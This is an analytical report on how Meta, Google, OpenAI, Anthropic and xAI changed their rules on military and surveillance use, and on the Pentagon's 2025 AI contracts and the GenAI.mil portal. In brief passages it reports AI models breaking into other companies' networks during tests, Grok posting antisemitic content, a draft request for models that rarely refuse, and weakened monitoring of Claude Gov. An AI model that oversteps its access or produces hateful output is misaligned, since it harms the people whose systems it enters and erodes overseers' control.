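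Meta calls Llama open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's definition, disagrees, partly because of the ban. The definition requires that anyone be allowed to use a system for any purpose. If Llama had met it, Meta would not have needed an exception for the Pentagon, but it also could not have objected to Chinese military use.

### Chinese researchers build a military tool on Llama

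On November 1, 2024, three days before Meta announced its exception, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The report described a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army.

The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, training it further on their own material for dialogue and question-answering on military subjects. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and give reliable information for operational decisions. The paper listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as possible future uses.

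Reuters found other cases. Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker that the US government had linked to the Chinese military, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare. Another paper described police using Llama to process data.

These papers show that the ban did not stop military researchers from using Llama, but they give little evidence of how useful it was. The ChatBIT paper reported that the tool outperformed some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, but it did not explain how the researchers measured capability or state whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, because they had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. But Meta had already done the expensive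 initial training, and fine-tuning normally needs far less data than training a model from scratch, which weakens her objection.

Meta also called the matter irrelevant, arguing that China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States in technology and that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. But Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the report as a reason for export controls on AI, according to Meyer (2024) in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*.

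### Meta's exception for the United States and its allies

On November 4, Meta said it was making Llama available to American government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 partners, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI. A Meta spokesperson said the company would also share the technology with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Deccan Herald.

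Some of the uses in the announcement were far from combat. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. But Scale AI was fine-tuning the model for missions such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". Anthropic's exception that year still banned weapons use and battlefield management, so it would probably have ruled out some of Scale AI's work.

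Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not name any military purpose that remained forbidden, though Meta's private terms may contain limits. He wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law, and he pointed to a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed.

Meta's reasons were partly commercial and political. Clegg argued that a global standard for open AI models would emerge with or without the United States, and that it should be American. A model that the Pentagon relies on is also harder for Washington to restrict. Deccan Herald reported that Meta's executives feared harsh regulation of open-source AI, and that the Reuters story had increased their fear.

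The exception was probably not a reaction to the Reuters story, though. Meyer thought three days was too little time to assemble so many partners, and Lockheed Martin's statement on the day of the announcement supports him. Lockheed Martin (2024) said its engineers had built Llama into an internal tool called LMText Navigator, which more than 40,000 of its American employees were already using. Either Meta had given permission before it told the public, or a large weapons maker had been using Llama in ways the license arguably forbade.

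Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer at the Australian National University, objected in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) that the decision seemed to violate Meta's own policy. Meta can waive its own license terms, so the exception was not a legal breach, but Assaad identifies a real problem for anyone who relies on the published rules. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, from 2025, repeats the military ban without mentioning an exception, and an August 2026 copy of its *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* doesn't mention one either. Anthropic at least states in its general policy that governments may get different terms. On a separate question-and-answer page, Meta tells government agencies and their partners to email a request if their intended use is prohibited.

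In September 2025 Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union (Galvin, 2025). Kaplan (2025) confirmed that the four earlier allies had had access since late 2024 and said that Meta might add more countries "in consultation with the US government".

The list now covers ten countries. It leaves out some members of NATO and the European Union, including Poland, which belongs to both. The extension conflicts with another part of the Llama 4 terms, which does not license multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to companies based in the European Union. A French defense contractor would therefore seem to need a second waiver to fine-tune such a model.

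### Permission without new access

Anthropic's and Meta's exceptions gave governments different things, though they look similar as written. An agency could run Claude on a classified network only after Anthropic and its cloud partners supplied it there. The agency therefore needed both permission to use the model and delivery of it, and Anthropic could withhold either.

Because Llama's weights were open, governments could use it for military work before Meta allowed them to. Users had downloaded Llama models more than 350 million times by August 2024, and an army laboratory could already have trained a copy on secret documents and used it to plan an operation. Kaplan says Llama suits secret work because agencies can keep sensitive data away from outside AI providers, adapt the model with their own data and run it on devices in the field. All three advantages come from the open weights, not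 from Meta's exception. The Chinese researchers also used the open weights, without Meta's permission.

Before Meta made the exception in November 2024, government users and contractors building products on Llama for the Pentagon risked breaching its license. That risk matters most to organizations that Meta could sue or that do business with it. Companies like Lockheed Martin have lawyers who check licenses, and a purchasing officer may hesitate to pay for a system whose main component is banned from military use. The exception also let Meta help the military openly. By September 2025, it was working with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command on a pilot project to speed up equipment repairs with AI and virtual reality.

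RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Meta has difficulty enforcing its remaining ban. The ban mainly restrains users who respect licenses, such as a Polish defense contractor, and hardly affects the Chinese military, which Meta most wanted to exclude.

### Meta's closed models

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first new AI model in a year, and did not release the weights. *Life After Llama* describes this as a departure from the company's open-weight strategy. Customers use the Muse models through Meta's own service, under separate terms that Meta revised on August 5, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

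Meta's 2024 and 2025 announcements granted permission for Llama by name, so they do not settle whether a military customer may use Muse. With a closed model, Meta could also block use by refusing to supply the model or cutting off an account. In 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements to bring AI from eight companies onto its classified networks. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* does not list Meta among them. Two of the eight, Nvidia and Reflection AI, work on open models. Integrators can keep using existing copies of Llama without such an agreement.

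In June 2026, American officials were asking Meta to share its AI models for review because of security and safety concerns, according to *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (Moon, 2026). They would not have needed to ask for a Llama model, because they could have downloaded it.

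## Google withdraws its weapons and surveillance pledge, February 2025

The pledge that Google withdrew in February 2025 applied only to Google and came out of a dispute over Project Maven, a program the Pentagon started in April 2017 to use machine learning in military intelligence. Google supplied technology for analyzing drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000.

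Google soon said it would let the Maven contract lapse. A week later, on June 7, 2018, Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as SpaceWar's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which later brought Claude onto classified networks, grew out of the same program.

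### What the pledge forbade

Google promised not to "design or deploy" AI in four areas:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, though Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits were substantially greater;
- weapons, and any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
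- technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The second clause depended on the words "principal" and "directly". It clearly ruled out guidance software for a missile and allowed a translation tool that an artillery unit used. Maven fell between these cases. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but an officer can use the labels to pick a target. It is therefore uncertain whether the pledge would have prohibited Maven, the project that led to it.

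The surveillance clause was narrower than it appears in many later summaries. Google had promised only to avoid surveillance that violated international norms, and it did not name the norms. The clause would have ruled out tracking an ethnic minority in order to persecute it, but probably not a camera network that police searched with a judge's permission.

Google judged its own compliance with its AI principles. In 2018 The Conversation's *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* criticized them for lacking independent oversight and for giving people harmed by Google's AI no way to bring a claim. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but he also wrote that Google would adapt its approach as it learned. A 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* states under the list of forbidden applications that "this list may evolve".

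The pledge allowed Google to do some military work. In the same 2018 post, Google wrote that it would continue to work with governments and the military in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google could therefore have served an army supply office that orders tents, whereas OpenAI's 2023 policy, read strictly, excluded such a customer.

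### The Pentagon's cloud and Project Nimbus

At first Google interpreted the pledge cautiously. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. The Pentagon later canceled that contract and in December 2022 chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, worth up to $9 billion in total.

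Google had not changed the four clauses in the meantime. The original contract would have had a single supplier, but under the replacement, four companies compete for individual orders, so Google could decline any order that conflicted with its pledge. Injuring people is also not the principal purpose of cloud storage, even when the customer is an army.

Project Nimbus, announced in April 2021, is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Workers at both companies condemned it in an anonymous letter that October, and their protest became a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid. They argued that the project had so little oversight that Israel would probably use it for violence against Palestinians. Google replied that Nimbus was for ordinary government ministries and was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military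 work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

Google's pledge classified technologies by their purpose, so an image-recognition service that a health ministry could use to sort scans did not count as a weapon. The protesters were concerned about who would use the service and for what. The contract reportedly bars the companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. If so, Google could have complied with the wording of its pledge when it signed the contract and still have been unable to stop the army from using the same service at a checkpoint.

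The public record does not settle whether Google broke the pledge. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) says it is unclear how far the company followed its principles, but adds that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project.

### The text of February 4, 2025

Google replaced its AI principles on Tuesday, February 4, 2025. The list of four forbidden applications had still been on its website the previous Thursday, according to Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration weeks earlier. The timing looks suspicious, but it does not show that the new administration asked for the change.

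| Subject | Principles before February 4, 2025 | Principles since then |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | Google will not design or deploy technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them |
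| Benefits and risks | Benefits must "substantially exceed" risks, and the forbidden applications stay forbidden | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" risks |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |

Google has weighed benefits against risks since 2018. Before February 2025, it ruled out building weapons regardless of the benefit, but it can now weigh them as it would any other product.

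Google also changed the role of international law, which used to limit the purposes its technologies could have. In the 2025 text of its *AI Principles*, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with international law and human rights, but also with "user goals" and "social responsibility". Google does not rank these aims. If a military user's goal is to destroy a bridge and Google's own staff doubt that the attack is lawful, the principles do not settle what Google should do.

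Some projects would fail both the old test and the new one. Biological weapons are one example, because a treaty that almost every country has joined bans them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) gives the example of facial recognition that China uses to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The new principles mention human rights, so Google could hardly help with such a system if its due diligence discovered what the customer was doing.

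The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, but they do not forbid missiles. No treaty specifically bans weapons that choose their own targets. Google's old pledge excluded work on missile guidance and on weapons that choose their own targets, but the new principles allow both if Google is satisfied with the oversight and thinks the benefits are large enough.

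Anti-personnel landmines are harder to classify. More than 160 countries have joined a treaty banning them, but the United States, where Google is based, has not. Google would have to decide whether the ban is "widely accepted".

The Stern Center called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and asked Google to list the safeguards it would use. That criticism goes a little too far, since critics can hold Google to a published commitment to international law. But the request was reasonable, because "due diligence" could mean months of investigation or a single form. Google (2026) reported a year later that the principles still guided its work. The oversight wording was unchanged on September 24, 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

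### The argument that democracies should lead

Google explained the change in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. The post also introduces an annual report and an updated safety framework. Its longest part covers the new principles but does not contain the words "weapons" or "surveillance". When reporters asked about the deleted passage, a spokesperson sent them the post, according to *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025).

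Hassabis and Manyika begin with how widely AI has spread. They write that it was a niche research topic in 2018, and that billions of people now use it and countless organizations build on it, much as they do with mobile phones and the internet. This makes a list of forbidden applications harder to apply, since a hospital and an air force may buy the same model. But Google had anticipated the problem in 2018, when it wrote that many technologies have multiple uses and worded the weapons clause around a technology's principal purpose for that reason. The spread of general-purpose models is a reason to clarify how the clause applies to them, but a weak reason to delete a ban on designing weapons.

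They also say that shared standards now exist. They cite frameworks from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies, and point out that Google bases its own reporting on the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. These could replace a company's private rules only if they covered the same things. NIST's framework is voluntary and helps an organization manage risks, but does not specify which products to refuse. The European Union's AI Act binds companies and bans most live facial recognition in public places, but it excludes military applications, as the Stern Center notes.

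Human Rights Watch argues that voluntary guidelines are no substitute for enforceable law, since a leading company like Google can suddenly drop its own bans. This is a persuasive argument for legislation, but it also implies that the 2018 pledge offered less protection than its admirers believed.

Hassabis and Manyika base their argument mainly on what they describe as a global competition for AI leadership. They write that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They conclude that companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security".

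Even if all of that is true, it doesn't explain why Google had to drop the pledge, which already allowed it to defend military networks and train soldiers. The argument works only if democracies also need Google's help with weapons and with surveillance the old clause ruled out, and Google did not state that they do. One could defend that claim for weapons. If authoritarian governments can compel their companies to arm them while the best American developers refuse, democratic armies may end up with worse equipment. The case for surveillance is much weaker, because competition with China gives a democracy no obvious reason to monitor its own residents, and the deleted clause covered only surveillance that violated accepted norms.

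The principles do not restrict Google to democratic customers either. Anthropic publishes criteria that include democratic oversight, and Meta named the countries covered by its exception. Google has no such list, so its statement that "democracies should lead" gives a reason for the change but does not limit who can benefit from it.

Amnesty International's *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025) objects to what Google could now sell, including technology for mass surveillance and drones for semi-automated "signature strikes", in which a military targets people based on their patterns of behavior without necessarily knowing who they are. Democracies have used both mass surveillance and signature strikes, so Amnesty's objection applies even if Google sells only to them. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC,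 criticizes the new language as too vague to exclude such uses.

Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) quotes a Google worker who described a widespread feeling among employees that the company should not be in the "business of war", a phrase from the opening of the 2018 Maven letter. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now deploy technology that can kill people directly, though Google had announced no weapons project. Employees immediately lost a written pledge they could quote to their managers, which the Maven protest had persuaded Google to write in 2018.

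### What changed for Google and for its customers

After it withdrew the pledge, Google could bid to design a targeting system for an army without contradicting its own principles, and it no longer had to explain why a particular contract fell outside the weapons clause. The withdrawal gave customers no new permissions.

It is harder to say which later deals depended on the change. Google won a Pentagon AI contract in July 2025, supplied a model for the department's GenAI.mil platform that December, and signed a classified agreement in April 2026 despite protests from some employees. The old pledge would have allowed a chatbot for military paperwork, and it might have allowed classified work, depending on the task.

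Google's rules for customers are in separate documents, and its log of changes to its cloud terms lists no loosening of use restrictions in February 2025. Users of its generative AI products must follow Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on December 17, 2024. The policy does not name weapons, but it forbids content that facilitates violence or illegal activity, so an ordinary customer who asked Gemini, Google's main AI model, to rank 20 buildings for an air strike would almost certainly violate it.

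Google prohibits customers from using its models to track or monitor people without their consent, a stricter rule on surveillance than it ever set for itself. Taken literally, the rule prohibits most police surveillance, even when a court has approved it, whereas the 2018 pledge covered only surveillance that violated international norms.

The standard cloud contract does name weapons. Under the October 2025 terms, Google (2025) bars customers from "High-Risk Activities", meaning those where the use or failure of the service could be expected to cause death, injury or damage. The examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control, life support and weaponry. Since the list includes air traffic control, Google was evidently thinking about reliability and liability rather than ethics, but the effect on a drone manufacturer is the same as that of an ethical ban. The terms also exclude anything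 subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, as Meta's Llama licenses do. In October 2026 Google extended these restrictions to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

In its acceptable use policy of July 2025, Google (2025) prohibits "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury", but lists it as an example of illegal activity, so a soldier's lawful use of force may fall outside the ban. The policy also prohibits "invasive" purposes without defining them.

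Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover developers who build products on its models. Under these terms, Google filters harmful content and keeps paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited period to detect violations. Developers who want looser safety settings may need Google's approval.

One of two ways around the customer rules is an exception in the generative AI policy. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said the December 2024 rewrite added no new rules, only simpler language and some exceptions for educational, artistic, journalistic or academic uses. The policy itself also allows exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harms. A police force searching for a kidnapped child could make that argument, and so could an intelligence agency. Google has not published criteria for judging such requests.

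A customer can also avoid the weapons restriction by negotiating its own contract. Government buyers are not automatically exempt. Google (2019) stated in its cloud terms for the US government that the services were not intended for high-risk activities, and it forbids those activities in its terms for purchases through the government's central buying schedule. But Google's standard cloud terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate agreement offline. A defense department with enough bargaining power can therefore ask Google to leave the weapons restriction out, and since February 2025 Google has had no public pledge that would oblige it to refuse.

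## The Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies, July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot. Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The head of the office spoke of uses in warfighting, intelligence and administration, but the Pentagon did not specify any missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

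### Dates and legal form

OpenAI's award came a month before the others. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon included it in its daily list of contracts on June 16. The next day, a CDAO official told Breaking Defense that the office would announce partnerships with other AI companies "in the coming weeks". The July announcement covered all four companies, which is probably why some later accounts date all four deals to July.

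HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page in a commercial database of federal contracts, gives June 16, 2025, as the start of OpenAI's agreement. The agreement was originally for one year, and the Pentagon later extended it to June 2027. Anthropic announced an initial term of two years for its agreement.

The public records list no award under xAI's name, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* shows an agreement with AIQ Phase LLC. This agreement is almost certainly xAI's, because it has the same value as the other three and its number comes directly after theirs.

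All four contracts are other transaction agreements, under which the companies have only the remedies they negotiated. The February 2026 agreement that put OpenAI's models on classified networks appears among the released documents as an amendment to OpenAI's 2025 contract, so it is probably an other transaction agreement too.

### How much money the Pentagon committed

The Pentagon could spend at most $200 million on each contract, the figure news reports often gave as its value. When it made the awards to OpenAI, Google and AIQ Phase, it committed $1,999,998 to each, about 1 percent of that maximum. Google's award notice, reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025), gives both figures. For Anthropic's agreement, HigherGov lists a maximum of $1,999,998 next to the announced value of $200 million.

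On March 31, 2026, a month after the classified amendment, OpenAI's record still listed about $2 million in committed funds, and the potential value had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may have paid OpenAI more under other contracts, through resellers or in classified spending that public databases leave out. But the records contain no evidence that OpenAI had received anything close to $200 million under this agreement.

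A much less well-known contract committed more money. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, gave OpenAI a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" and committed the full $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

### What the companies agreed to provide

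*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, which cover the original agreements with the four companies and later amendments. The Intercept obtained the documents by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted them on its website.

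The stated aim was to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Besides access to their best models, all four companies agreed to provide:

- feedback on the department's strategies for adopting frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models;
- briefings on how their models perform, how customers use them or may soon use them, and where the technology is heading;
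- forecasts of the risks that upcoming models and features might bring;
- training and seminars for military staff;
- tabletop exercises, in which the companies' engineers and policy experts work through simulated situations with Pentagon officials.

Google's agreement also covered seminars on "responsible AI" and briefings about how US adversaries use AI. Some of the companies' briefings would be classified.

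The stated purpose of the risk forecasts in the contracts is "to avoid strategic surprise". For example, a company training a model with much better hacking skills could warn the Pentagon before releasing it, so the military has time to prepare its defenses. Ordinary customers usually learn what a new model can do when the company releases it.

OpenAI had advertised part of this arrangement when it announced its contract in June 2025. It said its new program for government customers would offer custom national security models and insight into its future plans, The Washington Times reported. A large business can probably also get product briefings and help from a supplier's engineers, but classified briefings and a formal role in shaping the customer's AI strategy are rarer in commercial contracts.

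That advisory role creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that help the Pentagon decide how to adopt frontier AI also sell it. The Pentagon can compare the advice of four competitors, but all four benefit if it buys more AI.

### What the companies received in return

The Intercept reported that the agreements also allowed the department to give the companies benchmark datasets for military uses, briefings on "operational missions and threats", and its plans for adopting AI.

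A benchmark dataset is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. One for intelligence work might contain hundreds of reports and the conclusions that experienced analysts drew from them. A company could use it to find its model's mistakes and improve the next version. Public benchmarks can't easily replace such data, since they rarely resemble secret military work. The department's adoption plans are also valuable because a supplier that knows what the Pentagon intends to buy can start building it early.

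The contracts permitted this sharing, but the published passages do not show how much information the companies received. They do show that the Pentagon wanted to influence the models themselves. All four companies' agreements describe "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

### OpenAI engineers at military commands

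Under its amendment of February 27, 2026, OpenAI would place engineers within the military to help government employees install and use its system. The engineers could work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents security-cleared engineers and security-cleared safety researchers as part of the company's safeguards. Engineers on site may notice a misuse that OpenAI would miss from a distance. But their job under the amendment is to make the system work for the command. If the command relies on them for this, it may come to expect their help with any task the contract allows. OpenAI also said it would join a Pentagon working group of AI companies, cloud providers and officials to discuss new AI capabilities and privacy.

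This is much more support than an office worker gets with a ChatGPT subscription. The published wording doesn't specify how many engineers OpenAI would send or whether an engineer could refuse to help with a particular operation.

### What the government redacted

The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the pages it released. Later versions of the contracts add products and services for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also removed the whole text of a section called "System Oversight" from OpenAI's February amendment.

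That section might explain what OpenAI can monitor and who acts on a suspected violation. OpenAI has said publicly that it keeps control of access and monitoring, and the unredacted text could confirm or contradict this. The government also redacted the section on testing and refining OpenAI's "mission models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An earlier version, which OpenAI and the Pentagon call a draft, included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates".

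None of the released Google or xAI documents contains an oversight section. This does not establish that the two companies have less oversight than OpenAI, because The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks when it published its article. Those agreements are the fair comparison to OpenAI's February amendment.

### Criticism of the contracts

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that the documents appeared to be the first to detail how closely the AI companies and the Pentagon work together. She described engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also doubted the companies' "red lines" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because the companies had earlier signed contracts that mentioned autonomous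 systems.

The provisions on briefings, exercises and staff support Goodfriend's point about closeness well, but her point about red lines is weaker. "Autonomous systems" can mean an unarmed supply drone or a program that defends a network, and the published passages do not commit any company to building a weapon that chooses its own targets. A company could work on autonomous systems and still forbid lethal autonomous warfare. However, the redacted passages could cover work closer to what Goodfriend describes.

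Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk forecasts, saying that those the companies had offered so far contained little evidence and emphasized risks that suit their interests, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic should help design safeguards for the military, because both had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She wanted independent assessments instead.

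Khlaaf is right that a company has a reason to play down the faults of a product it is selling. But only the developer knows much about an unreleased model, so an outside assessor could not easily replace its forecasts. The Pentagon can use these forecasts as warnings and still test each model itself, as it does before approving a Claude model for operations. It would be dangerous for officials to rely on the forecasts instead of those tests.

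Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on the documents. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company's tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defense. He said its signed agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. He addressed part of Goodfriend's criticism but not Khlaaf's objection to the forecasts.

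Critics had asked about testing when the Pentagon made the awards. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that the CDAO did not explain whether or how it had vetted the four companies' models beforehand. A defense official said only that the office would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called this a missed opportunity to explain the testing. He accepted experiments with the models but wanted evidence that they were reliable before anyone used them for intelligence analysis or operational plans.

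Khlaaf argued that even experiments carry risks. If a company fine-tunes a model on secret military data, for example, an outsider might recover some of the data from the model's answers. The benchmark datasets in the contracts would create this risk only if a company used them for training, or gave other customers a model trained on them. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it conducts "rigorous safety testing" and does not share its model weights, but gave no details of any tests for the Pentagon.

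### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal AI portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow.

The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Until then, Google's model had been largely the only option for the portal's general chatbot users for almost nine months. The Pentagon did not add Claude, because its dispute with Anthropic had derailed the plan to do so.

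The approved versions of the models run at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can upload files and build custom versions of it for repetitive work, such as filling out travel forms. This is close to what a business customer gets, apart from the secure hosting. The portal gives employees an approved alternative to the public chatbots that Shanahan believed people in the Pentagon were already using against the rules in 2025.

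By May 2026, more than 1.3 million of the 3 million people with access to GenAI.mil had used it, the department said in a statement quoted by DW. That is a large share, but it may include people who tried it only once. They also had a strong reason to log in, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told every member of the department in a December memo to start using the portal immediately. He wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Fortune, 2026). The department also said that GenAI.mil had cut many tasks "from months to days", but the number of users is not evidence of that, and the statement as quoted by DW does not name the tasks.

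### Which awards the old rules would have blocked

OpenAI's 2023 policy would have been the greatest obstacle to these contracts. OpenAI's award covers prototypes for both "warfighting and enterprise domains", and the old ban, read strictly, excluded both. After OpenAI dropped the ban in January 2024, it could sign the contract without writing an exception for government customers, though each warfighting prototype still had to comply with its remaining rules on weapons and harm.

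Google's 2018 pledge allowed much military work, so it probably would not have prevented the company from signing the contract. It would have mattered only if the Pentagon later asked for a prototype that the pledge ruled out, such as software that guides an armed drone to its target.

Anthropic's 2023 policy would have allowed the administrative prototypes and much of the analysis, but not all of the warfighting work. By July 2025, Anthropic could use its government exception to negotiate different terms for some of the work that policy would have prohibited.

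Much of the work the Pentagon bought under the four agreements fell outside the old rules. Neither OpenAI's usage policy nor Google's pledge prohibited briefing generals on future models, forecasting risks or joining a tabletop exercise.

xAI would be the best test of how much the rule changes mattered, if it had no military ban to drop. The public objections to its award were about other matters. Shortly before the announcement, Grok had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about those posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data and whether Musk was improperly benefiting from his time in government, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025).

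xAI nevertheless got the same ceiling as the other three companies and, if AIQ Phase is its contracting company, the same initial $1,999,998. The Pentagon thus offered no visible premium to companies that had changed their rules. It is harder to tell whether it would have turned away a company that kept a full ban, because none of the four still had one by the time of the awards.

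## What government customers could do by January 2026 that others could not

By January 2026, all four companies with Pentagon agreements could serve military users. The evidence of how those users' terms differed from other customers' is clearest for Anthropic, because its lawsuit put sworn statements into the court record. In her order of August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. The table, based mainly on those facts, compares an ordinary customer of commercial Claude with a Pentagon user of Claude Gov.

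| Subject | Ordinary customer, commercial Claude | Pentagon user, Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | No tracking of people's communications without consent | Analysis and "certain intelligence collection" allowed |
| Hacking | No malicious cyber operations | Offensive cyber operations allowed |
| Mass surveillance of Americans, lethal autonomous warfare | Banned, under wider rules on surveillance and weapons | Banned, but only by contract |
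| Refusals | Model may refuse classified material | Model refuses classified material less often, according to Anthropic |
| Monitoring | Real-time checks that can sometimes intervene | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and no power to intervene |
| Place of use | Anthropic's own service or a commercial cloud | Partner companies' platforms, including some on classified networks |

### What the Pentagon's policy permitted

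Anthropic's June 2024 exception covered analyzing intelligence but not collecting it, so an agency could give Claude messages it had already intercepted but could not use the model to help intercept more. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work also allowed some collection. Lin's order does not specify which kinds, except that mass surveillance of Americans was banned.

The permission for offensive cyber operations went further. A military unit might, for example, break into an enemy's air defense network to copy its data or shut it down. A private company that asked commercial Claude for help with a similar intrusion would almost certainly violate Anthropic's general policy, even if the network's owner had attacked the company first.

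It is unclear when Anthropic granted these permissions. The order describes the policy as of January 2026, ten months after the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a new deployment, and Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, so some of the permissions may have been only weeks old.

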